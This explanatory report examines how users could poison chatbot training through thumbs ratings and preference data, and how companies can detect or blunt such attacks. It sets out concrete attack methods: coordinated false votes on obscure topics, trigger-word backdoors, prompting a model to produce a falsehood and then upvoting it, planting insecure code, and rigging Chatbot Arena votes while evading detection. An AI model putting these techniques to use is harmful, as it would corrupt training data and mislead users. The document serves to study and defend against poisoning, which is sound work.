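Spammers also had advantages that a general protest against a chatbot would lack. Each false vote helped deliver a particular kind of message, and the spammers made money when those messages got through. They could also concentrate their votes on their own emails, so the millions of honest votes on other messages did little to offset them.

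## Can a few users plant a chosen falsehood or behaviour?

Chatbot users attempting targeted poisoning could copy the email spammers and concentrate their false ratings on one topic.

### What 181 clicks can do to one topic

Suppose a company has collected a million thumbs ratings, 80% of them positive. The answer to one obscure question has 300 of these ratings, 240 up and 60 down. If a coordinated group adds 181 thumbs-down, most of that answer's ratings become negative, with 241 down and 240 up. Those 181 clicks are less than 0.02% of all the ratings. If the group spread them evenly over every topic, the overall share of positive ratings would fall only from 80% to 79.99%.

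To reverse a majority, attackers need one more click than the gap between thumbs-up and thumbs-down on that topic. The size of the whole dataset doesn't matter. A question with 30,000 ratings split 80/20 would take 18,001 clicks. Obscure topics are the easiest to attack because they get few ratings. Misleading a reward model may be harder than this, because the model also learns from honest ratings of similar answers.

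However, voting down a true answer doesn't plant a chosen false one. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the model starts out answering "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. "Canberra" has the 300 ratings above, and "Sydney" has 20, six of them thumbs-up. A reward model that exactly matched each answer's share of thumbs-up would score "Canberra" 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.30. The table shows the result of reinforcement learning with $\beta=0.1$.

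| How the group uses its 181 clicks | Score for "Canberra" | Score for "Sydney" | Chance the model answers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| Thumbs-down on "Canberra" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8% |
| Thumbs-up on "Sydney" | 0.80 | 0.93 | 71% |

The clicks have far more effect as thumbs-up for "Sydney", because that answer has so few honest ratings to outweigh them. But users can only rate answers the chatbot gives them. If it says "Sydney" 0.4% of the time, the group would need about 40,000 attempts to collect 181 such answers. Attackers therefore need another way to get the falsehood into the data.

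### Attackers who can write training examples

An ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and rate the model's answers, while someone who contributes to a public preference dataset can also write the answers being rated. Several well-known experiments gave the attacker more power than an ordinary user has, so their success rates don't directly apply to thumbs ratings.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an intermediate case. Their simulated attacker was an annotator who wrote prompts and chose the better of two answers, but did not write the answers. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, in this case a secret word. The annotator added the word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better, so that anyone who knew the word could later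 get the model to comply with such requests.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean version with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73.3% of test pairs containing the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of its training data, or 212 examples, lowered that to 42.5%. The chat model trained with that reward model was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor emerged only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 examples, was poisoned. An attack confined to requests about murder needed only 3%, though it had limited effect on other subjects.

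Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggest the reinforcement learning stage is harder to poison because the attacker no longer labels the answers. Their setup also helped the attacker by reusing the poisoned prompts in that stage, which a company doesn't have to do.

Attackers who write the answers need no trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make an 11-billion-parameter model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. They then measured the share of test prompts whose top-scoring answer mentioned the subject in the intended tone, and counted an attack as successful if that share kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds of training.

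By that standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model praised the subject in response to at least 95% of the test prompts. An attack that strong would be easy to notice, because the model would bring up a subject such as Coca-Cola even in answers to unrelated questions.

Vulnerability varies widely between models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested 22 models with DPO. They poisoned 3% of the training pairs so that an everyday sentence at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a particular name. Averaged over four names, the rate of mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14b.

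Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion model and 54 for the 32-billion model. Fu and colleagues also tried to make answers worse whenever the trigger was present, by swapping the labels on 5% of the pairs in another dataset. Helpfulness fell much more than truthfulness or honesty, so it may be easier to make a model less helpful than less truthful.

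### Learning a preference without acting on it

Poisoning had a much weaker effect in an October 2026 test of preference training. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make models speak negatively of AI whenever a prompt concerned it. They poisoned 10% of the pairs, so that the preferred answer took a negative view of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without that view.

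After DPO, Pythia-2.8B expressed the negative view in 30% of its answers to new prompts about AI, and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%, up from 1% for both. In the same researchers' main experiments, where models learned by imitating example answers, attacks succeeded 82% to 100% of the time with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. They ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two training methods is large.

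Both models learned the poisoned preference, despite the weak result. After training, they assigned a higher probability to the negative answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, up from less than 7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO may explain the weak result, because it rewards the difference in probability between two answers rather than the probability of either one.

Suppose a model gives a particular negative answer 0.1% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If training cuts the neutral answer to 0.01% and leaves the negative one at 0.1%, the negative answer becomes ten times as likely as the neutral one. But the model still gives the negative answer only once in a thousand times, and the probability lost by the neutral answer has gone to other answers.

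A theoretical comparison also suggests that DPO may keep a model closer to its starting point than RLHF does when an attacker's target behaviour is far away. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many false comparisons the attacker needs to pull the model to within a chosen distance of the target. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the training setup and can construct almost any comparison, so it doesn't show how many clicks a real user would need.

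However, companies can't rely on DPO as a defence. Fu and colleagues also trained models with DPO, using a smaller share of poisoned pairs, and some of those models mentioned the planted name in most answers.

### An attacker with only prompts and thumbs

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025; later revised) is the closest test of thumbs ratings. The attacker can only send prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like any other user, and cannot edit the training data or write the model's answers.

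The attacker needs false answers to rate, so they write prompts that make the model give the chosen falsehood on some attempts and an ordinary answer on others. They then rate the false answers up, the ordinary ones down, or both. The company later trains on these conversations along with everyone else's, and the model becomes more likely to give the falsehood even without the attacker's prompts.

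The mixture of answers matters because training has little to change if the model already gives the falsehood every time. In a simplified case with two possible answers, let $p$ be the probability that the attacker's prompt produces the false one. A thumbs-up then shifts the model towards it roughly in proportion to $1-p$. The attacker gets a false answer to rate in only a fraction $p$ of attempts, so the average effect per attempt is proportional to

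$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half and close to zero when the false answer almost always or almost never appears. In the Canberra example, "Sydney" appeared 0.4% of the time, so ordinary questions would have given the attacker almost no false answers to upvote.

Hilel and colleagues found that the change carried over beyond these unusual prompts to ordinary questions. In their first experiment, they invented two animals and tried to make Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, accept made-up facts about them. They trained it on 2,000 examples using KTO, a method that uses single answers marked good or bad. Of these examples, 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset and stood in for honest users' ratings.

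They then asked multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the planted claim or to an ordinary answer. The planted claim had the higher probability 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. When the attacker's prompts also included the kind of question other users might ask, the figure rose to 65%. An attacker who could write the answers directly, rather than only rate them, reached 97%.

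The researchers also tried to plant false financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500, and to make the model write insecure code. The code omitted a check that protects against interception of data sent to a website. The table shows the multiple-choice results for all three targets.

| Target | Poisoned examples | Other examples | Chosen before | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
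| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The news result is the most worrying, because only about 1% of the examples were poisoned. Before poisoning, the model chose the false headline about a third of the time, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to the model being fairly weak and often making things up. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, it chose the false news 75% to 87% of the time, and most of the effect came from the first hundred.

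One person could produce a hundred such ratings in less than two hours if half of the attempts gave the false answer and the attacker sent two prompts a minute. The model's general ability also changed little. On a short test of knowledge in many subjects, it scored about 63% before training and around 60% or slightly higher afterwards, so a company that checked only such scores might miss the attack.

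### What happened when the model answered freely

Because most people don't ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, Hilel and colleagues also asked open questions in the revised version of their paper and let the model answer in its own words. A stronger language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained the planted claim or showed its influence. Stating the claim made up 70% of the score, and subtler signs, such as a suspicious tone, made up 30%. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4, so subtler signs alone were not enough.

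In the standard runs, the planted facts did not appear in free answers, and their rate reached 16% only when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Few attackers could supply half of a popular chatbot's ratings. The multiple-choice results are therefore good evidence that clicks can change which of two claims a model assigns the higher probability, but poor evidence that it will state the false one in free answers.

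Insecure code, by contrast, reached 60% even when the model wrote freely. This may be because the model could already write both the secure and insecure versions, which differ by a single setting, whereas a question about an unknown animal has countless possible answers. If so, attackers may find it easier to change an existing behaviour than to add a new fact. This remains a guess, because only one type of security flaw was tested.

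The multiple-choice results could still matter for some real conversations. When a user asks whether the S&P 500 really fell 9% yesterday, the model only has to accept or reject the false claim. A poisoned model might confirm a rumour that it wouldn't have brought up itself. The free-answer test didn't measure this, because its questions left the claims out.

The training method mattered too. When Hilel and colleagues repeated the attack with DPO, the effects were much smaller. This is limited comfort to a company with thumbs ratings, because DPO needs paired responses and thumbs ratings don't come in pairs.

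### How far the test is from a real chatbot

Zephyr-7B is much smaller than today's leading chatbots, and Hilel and colleagues planted only a few kinds of content in it. A larger model's existing knowledge may make a false headline harder to plant, but the model may also learn more from each example. Fu and colleagues' experiments had mixed results for model size, so they give no reason to assume either that a large chatbot is safe or that it is as easy to influence as Zephyr.

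The thumbs also had unusually strong influence in this test because KTO trained the model directly on them, with no separate reward for accuracy or safety. In a mixed reward like Meta's, where hearts were only one part, the other parts could outweigh a planted preference, but a score that can't detect the falsehood wouldn't counteract it.

A reward model may add another obstacle for attackers. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the chat model took about ten times as much. Their attack used pairs of answers and a secret word, so the ratio may not hold for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

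The honest ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* did little to counter the malicious ones because they covered unrelated subjects and came from a dataset that Zephyr had already learned from. In a real product, users might mark the false headline down or the correct news up. A few honest ratings on the same claim could matter more than thousands on other subjects.

Hilel and colleagues did not attack a deployed chatbot, and they acknowledge that companies' private filters may already stop such attacks. They contacted major providers about the weakness. Their experiments show that someone who can only send prompts and rate responses can influence a model in the laboratory, but not that anyone has done so to a commercial product.

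### The number of poisoned examples or their share

The danger to a large chatbot depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. If the attacker needs 10% of the data and honest users supply a million ratings, the attacker must add about 111,000. If a few hundred examples are enough regardless of the total, one person could supply them.

Some experiments don't show whether the effect of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number. Fu and colleagues found that the planted name appeared more often as they raised the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, but they kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned examples rose too.

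Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data probably matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran the reinforcement learning stage twice, the backdoor appeared but was weaker than with 5% and a single run, even though the double run trained the model on more poisoned prompts in total.

The strongest evidence on how many poisoned examples an attack needs comes from a different kind of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. The attack relied on planting documents in the training data, which chatbot users can't do with a rating button, so 250 documents can't be equated with 250 thumbs ratings.

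Clean data can even make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues showed this in November 2026 with several kinds of poisoned data that had little effect alone. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

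When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, but not if it mentioned another name. The name became a trigger only because these clean examples showed the same task without it. They found the same pattern in two experiments that planted other behaviours.

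| Planted behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without them | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reads a marked digit as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the digit experiment, the effect also appeared in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. The researchers put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They then tested whether the patch also made the classifier misread 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 made this error six times as common. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits made it slightly rarer, so the result depended on which digits the clean images showed, not just on how many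 were added.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every training example contains both the task and the trigger, nothing in the data shows which one the strange behaviour belongs to, and the model mostly links it to the task. Clean examples of the same task separate the two. The fraction of the behaviour that the trigger then produces is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

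Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

If $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the researchers' illustrative values, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With the same matching data but only 500 poisoned examples, $L$ is 25%, and with 50 it is 3%. So in this model, the number of poisoned examples limits how high $L$ can go, and the matching clean data determines how close it gets to that limit.

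The German experiments broadly fit this account. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 and varied the share, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned and fell to zero when all the examples were poisoned. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples was enough to predict the result, and a given share could work in a large dataset but fail in a small one.

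Models learn from data in small batches, and adding more clean examples did weaken the attack once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. A hundred false ratings among a million could easily fall below that point. With batches of 1,000, for example, only about one batch in ten would contain a false rating.

These experiments used small models that learned by imitating text, not from ratings. They also planted behaviours that needed a trigger, whereas someone spreading a falsehood usually wants everyone to see it. A topic might act as a trigger if, for example, an attacker planted praise for one company's products and honest users rated answers about its competitors. The honest ratings could then help the model learn to praise only that company. This is only a possibility, because Clarke and colleagues did not test it with ratings.

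A million ratings therefore offer less protection than one might expect. Honest ratings on unrelated topics may do little against a focused attack, and those on similar topics could conceivably make it more effective. Honest ratings of the disputed claim itself directly counter the attack, but an obscure topic may have only a few hundred of these.

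## Can false ratings be detected and discounted?

When there are too few honest ratings to outweigh an attack, the company has to find the false ratings and delete them or give them less weight. A false click looks like any other, so filters have to compare each rating with ratings of similar answers, the same user's other ratings, or other people's ratings of the same answer. *SAFER* (2025) notes that most research on poisoned preference data demonstrates attacks, and much less deals with detection or repair.

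### Checking one rating at a time

Ju and colleagues tested several filters on SafetyMix, their simulation in which honest and hostile users label messages as safe or unsafe. The simplest filter judges each label separately, using a procedure called cross-validation:

1. Divide the labelled messages into equal parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat this for every part.
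3. Delete every message whose label differs from the prediction.
4. Train a classifier on what is left, and use it to clean the small validation set that determines when training stops.
5. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

Holding labels out of training matters because a classifier can memorise a false label it was trained on and then predict that same label. With thumbs ratings, the classifier would predict whether an answer gets a thumbs-up. It still learns from both honest and false labels, so the filter works only if most labels on similar messages are honest.

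### Adding the user's record

People who submit one false label often submit more. Ju and colleagues therefore tried deleting everything from any user who disagreed with the classifier too often. A combined filter deleted the worst users entirely and then removed doubtful labels from the rest. A softer version scored each label $x$ by mixing its own plausibility with the user's record:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(U(x)\setminus x)$$

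$$f(x)=y\,p+(1-y)(1-p)$$

For a thumbs rating, $y$ is 1 for up and 0 for down, and $p$ is the classifier's predicted chance of a thumbs-up. If $p$ is 0.9, a thumbs-up has a plausibility $f$ of 0.9 and a thumbs-down has a plausibility of 0.1. $U(x)\setminus x$ is the set of the same user's other ratings, and $g$ is their average plausibility. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rating itself counts. The filter deletes ratings that score below a chosen threshold.

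Suppose an honest user and a hostile user rate the same five answers, and the hostile user always presses the opposite button.

| Answer | Predicted chance of thumbs-up | Honest user's click | Plausibility | Hostile user's click | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Up | 0.9 | Down | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Up | 0.8 | Down | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Down | 0.8 | Up | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Down | 0.9 | Up | 0.1 |
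| 5 | 0.4 | Up | 0.4 | Down | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that looks only at single ratings deletes the honest thumbs-up on the fifth answer and keeps the false thumbs-down. The honest user's other four ratings average 0.85 and the hostile user's average 0.15. If the filter gives equal weight to this average and the rating's own score ($\alpha=0.5$), the honest rating scores 0.625 and the false one 0.375, so the filter keeps the honest rating and deletes the false one.

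But a user's good record can also protect a false rating. If the hostile user had rated the first four answers honestly and then given a false rating with a plausibility of 0.2, that rating would score 0.525 and be kept, though the simpler filter would have caught it.

### How well the filters worked

The table shows the final classifier's error rate when half the users were honest and the other half behaved as described. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of who was hostile.

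| The other half of the users | No filter | By example | By user | User and example | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also honest | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Lazy: 80% random labels | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
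| Submit only disguised unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the avoidable damage done by users who deliberately reversed labels. It caught 83% of the bad examples, although almost half of its deletions were mistakes. Losing some good data did less harm than keeping false labels. When all users were honest, filtering raised the error rate by at most two points.

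In the last row, every filter that deleted data made the classifier worse. The dishonest users in this row submitted unsafe text without obvious signs such as swearing, and always marked it safe. The classifier used for checking was trained on the same data, in which such text was always labeled "safe", so its predictions tended to match their labels. Its predictions were more likely to conflict with honest users' rare "unsafe" labels. At the published detection rates, filtering 200 messages by example would remove about 12 of the 100 false labels and 29 of the 100 honest ones.

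The user filter found 63% of these false labels with hardly any false alarms but still had the highest error rate, so poor detection doesn't explain everything. Ju and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the data also mattered, since it contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe text. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to an invented fact that nobody else has asked about benefits from a similar gap, because the classifier has no honest ratings of that claim to learn from.

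Xu and colleagues applied a user filter to real thumbs ratings from BlenderBot 3, and it helped only a little. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings matched crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% without the filter. But when the researchers added the filtered ratings to crowdworkers' labels, the reward model's accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones fell from 90.4% to 87.6%. Many of the misleading ratings were probably sincere, and a filter built to find unusual users can't remove a mistake that many users share.

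### Learning from people who always lie

A company can learn as much from a user who always presses the wrong button as from one who always presses the right one, if it can tell them apart. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) uses this idea to recover correct labels instead of deleting false ones. The method comes from automated essay scoring, where researchers must account for strict and lenient graders.

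Several users label each message. Latent class analysis, a statistical model, assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups and that each user has a fixed probability of labeling a message "safe" in each group. It starts with rough estimates of these probabilities, uses them to sort the messages, re-estimates them from the sorted messages, and repeats until the results settle.

Suppose 70% of messages are safe. One honest user, who is right 95% of the time, marks a message safe, and four hostile users, who are wrong 95% of the time, mark it unsafe. A majority vote would call it unsafe. If the model has learned these tendencies, it compares

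$$0.7\times0.95^5\approx0.54\quad\text{with}\quad 0.3\times0.05^5\approx0.00000009$$

and concludes that the message is almost certainly safe. If the four had clicked at random, their labels would tell it nothing, and the honest user's label alone would put the odds at about 44 to 1. The model would also struggle to work out which user was honest, because random clickers don't consistently agree or disagree with anyone.

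In Ilagan's simulations, each of 200 messages received labels from five of 50 simulated users. When 90% of the users were hostile and reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels accurately and always beat majority voting. When 90% instead gave mostly random labels, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority voting.

The labels alone don't show which hidden group is safe, because swapping honest and hostile users would produce the same pattern. Ilagan assumed the larger group was safe. With thumbs ratings, the company would have to assume most answers are good.

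The data requirements are harder to meet. There must be at least twice as many messages as users, each user must have used both labels, and users must have rated some of the same messages. Most chatbot answers get at most one rating, and many people rate only once. A company could show the same answer to several users, but this would take up their time and could expose private conversations. The method also assumes that each user's tendencies stay the same. Someone who rated recipes honestly but lied about one company's products would look reliable.

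### What false votes cost on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence on detecting false votes comes from Chatbot Arena, the site where people choose between two models' answers. In the studies below, the votes are used to rank models on a public leaderboard, not to train them.

Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, so an attacker must first recognise the target model's answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations built on real voting records, lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes. Casting those votes took about 206,000 prompts, because most pairs didn't include the target. Lifting a model from 129th to 125th took only 381 votes.

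The same work estimates the attacker's cost as

$$C=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, such as prompts, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three costs are for an account, an action and the classifier. The brackets mean rounding up. Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. If Arena counted each prompt only once, the attacker would need a new one every time, at about $2.20 each. For 206,000 prompts, that comes to more than $450,000.

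Attacking a chatbot's thumbs ratings would be easier, because the attacker already knows which model they are rating and can choose the topic. With a limit of 20 ratings per account, an attacker could make the 181 clicks in the earlier example with only ten accounts. Limits work better against a broad protest, where they stop people who rate every answer from outvoting everyone else. However, the company also loses ratings from sincere users who rate often.

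Blocking bots is also difficult. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sent 100 automated queries to the live Arena and got past its bot checks. They cast only "tie" votes to avoid distorting the ranking. When the leaderboard study appeared a few months later, Arena's developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Another defence tests whether a user's votes fit the pattern of past votes. In simulations, it caught attackers who voted randomly whenever the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. Arena could catch these attackers by publishing slightly altered scores, but larger alterations would make the leaderboard less accurate.

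One of the attacks in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) manipulated every vote, even when the target model wasn't in the pair, because each result slightly shifts the other models' scores. When the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding unlikely votes, whoever cast them. At the strictest setting, the filter threw out any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. Their two best attacks still raised the target model by six and seven places, compared with ten and nine at the loosest setting. Such a filter also deletes honest votes. If the weaker model is better for 25% of users, the filter discards all their votes for it.

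A company could look for many accounts that suddenly give the same claim the same thumbs rating. A burst of 181 thumbs-up for an answer that had 20 ratings would stand out. But the ratings in a burst can be sincere, for example when a new version of a chatbot gives many people the same bad answer. Attackers can also avoid creating a burst by spreading their clicks over several weeks.

### Training methods that expect false labels

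A developer can change the training method so that false labels have less influence, instead of deleting suspicious ratings beforehand. Robust DPO, described earlier, corrects for an assumed rate of random flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a rate of 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise, but BlenderBot's thumbs ratings were only about as informative as accurate ratings would be if 26% of them were flipped.

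In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treated false labels as rare outliers. Their method allows individual comparisons to depart from the reward model's predictions, but penalises each departure to keep departures rare. They proved that the method can learn the true reward and identify the outliers if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant 10% of false labels would break that condition, however much data the company collected.

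Deliberate flips need a different approach, because an attacker can choose the ones that do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, delete the comparisons that would be most dangerous if they were false, without trying to find out which ones are. In the simplified models they analysed, the effect of flipping comparison $i$ on each training step is

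$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\rVert$$

where $\psi$ is a list of numbers describing an answer to prompt $x_i$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta$ is the same setting as in DPO. The more the two answers differ, the more a flip can do. The developer can calculate this before training, and an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. The method ranks the comparisons by $s_i$ and removes the top $K$, the largest number of flips that the developer expects. A gentler version keeps them with less weight.

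Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them flipped, and measured each trained model's distance from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest $s_i$, deletion reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the gentler version reduced it to 0.064. This was the ideal case for the defence, because it deleted exactly the comparisons the attacker had flipped.

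An attack aimed at a chosen target behaviour was harder to stop. With a penalty that kept the model near its starting point, the distance was 0.130, and adding deletion lowered it only to 0.118. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack because it discarded good data. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets $K$ too low, and the method discards more honest labels than necessary if $K$ is too high. The main experiments and the guarantee apply to simple models, not to full-sized chatbots. The method also needs paired answers, which thumbs ratings don't provide.

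### Limiting what a false rating can do

A company can also give all user ratings a small weight in the reward. In the earlier example, 181 false thumbs-up for "Sydney" raised the model's chance of naming it as Australia's capital from 0.4% to 71%. If the ratings make up only 10% of the reward and the rest scores both answers equally, the same attack raises the chance from 29% to 43%. The small weight makes the attack much weaker, but it also weakens the honest ratings, which had almost eliminated the wrong answer at full weight. This does little harm if the other 90% of the reward scores the correct answer higher.

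Comparing users' ratings with paid experts' labels works best when answers can be checked. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to monitor paid annotators with test questions, and notes that preference data often has no correct label because annotators differ. Experts are also expensive, so the company must choose what they check. In a random 1% sample of a million ratings, they would see only about two of the 181 false clicks. If the company instead sent them claims whose ratings had changed sharply, checking Australia's capital once would be enough to judge every rating of that answer.

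A chatbot may give some false answers only because the attacker's prompts asked for them, as in Hilel and colleagues' laboratory attack. A company could exclude ratings of answers whose wording or content the user had dictated. This would block the easiest form of that attack, but it would also discard many sincere ratings of role-play, translations and edited text. An attacker could then try prompts that hint at the false claim rather than dictate it.

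Tests before release can catch an attack that every filter missed, if they cover the affected subject. General knowledge scores may not reveal the attack, so it would be more useful to question the old and new models on the topics that drew unusual ratings and have people check the answers that changed. This takes staff time and delays the release.

### Honest people who look like trolls

Any filter that treats disagreement as suspicious will also remove people with unusual but sincere views. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured this with two datasets in which other checks had already identified the unreliable participants ("spammers"). The first dataset had 123 people, 19 of them spammers, who judged whether 350 items were harmful. The second had 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, who answered a survey.

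The researchers ranked people with three common measures of reliability and removed those who scored lowest. On the first dataset, two of the measures helped slightly when they removed no more than about 4% of people. On the second dataset, no measure classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants and usually made opinions look more uniform than they were.

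Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas honest people with minority opinions gave more varied answers. A filter that looks for erratic or unusual answers can therefore remove honest people instead of spammers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as how long people spend on a task and how they do on questions with known answers.

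Zhao and colleagues found that even careful people may disagree too much for agreement to be a useful test. They asked four motivated students to compare essays by different models, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (a kappa of 0.27). The researchers think comparing users' overall rankings of models may work better, since these tend to agree more than individual choices. Thumbs ratings don't provide such a ranking, because a user normally sees only one model.

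Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction, so it doesn't average out. The changed verdicts also mean that whoever sets the filter partly decides what counts as harmful.

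Because hostile users are rare, even an accurate test can flag mostly honest people. Suppose a million honest people and 1,000 hostile ones rate answers often enough to have a record. A test that catches every hostile user but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 11,000 people, of whom 10,000 are honest. If those honest people disproportionately speak a minority dialect or prefer shorter answers, deleting their ratings will make the chatbot worse for people like them. Giving flagged ratings less weight until someone has checked a sample would do less damage than deleting them.

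### What companies disclose

Meta's researchers published the method and results of the user filter they applied to BlenderBot's ratings. Chatbot Arena has also described its defences. According to Zhao and colleagues, it compares users' votes with past voting patterns, runs two bot checks, limits daily votes from each internet address and removes the most frequently repeated prompts.

In a 2022 paper quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic said it "did not filter workers based on agreement", but it banned a small number of paid annotators whose work was very poor. OpenAI did filter its annotators by agreement, according to its own paper from the same year. Neither policy shows how the companies now treat thumbs ratings from the public.

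Secrecy helps in practice, since the simulated attackers on Arena escaped detection by copying a public ranking. But it prevents outsiders from checking how many false ratings a filter misses or whose honest ratings it removes. Anthropic also separates feedback from user IDs, so any filter based on a person's record would have to run before that separation or rely on an anonymous code that links the person's ratings.
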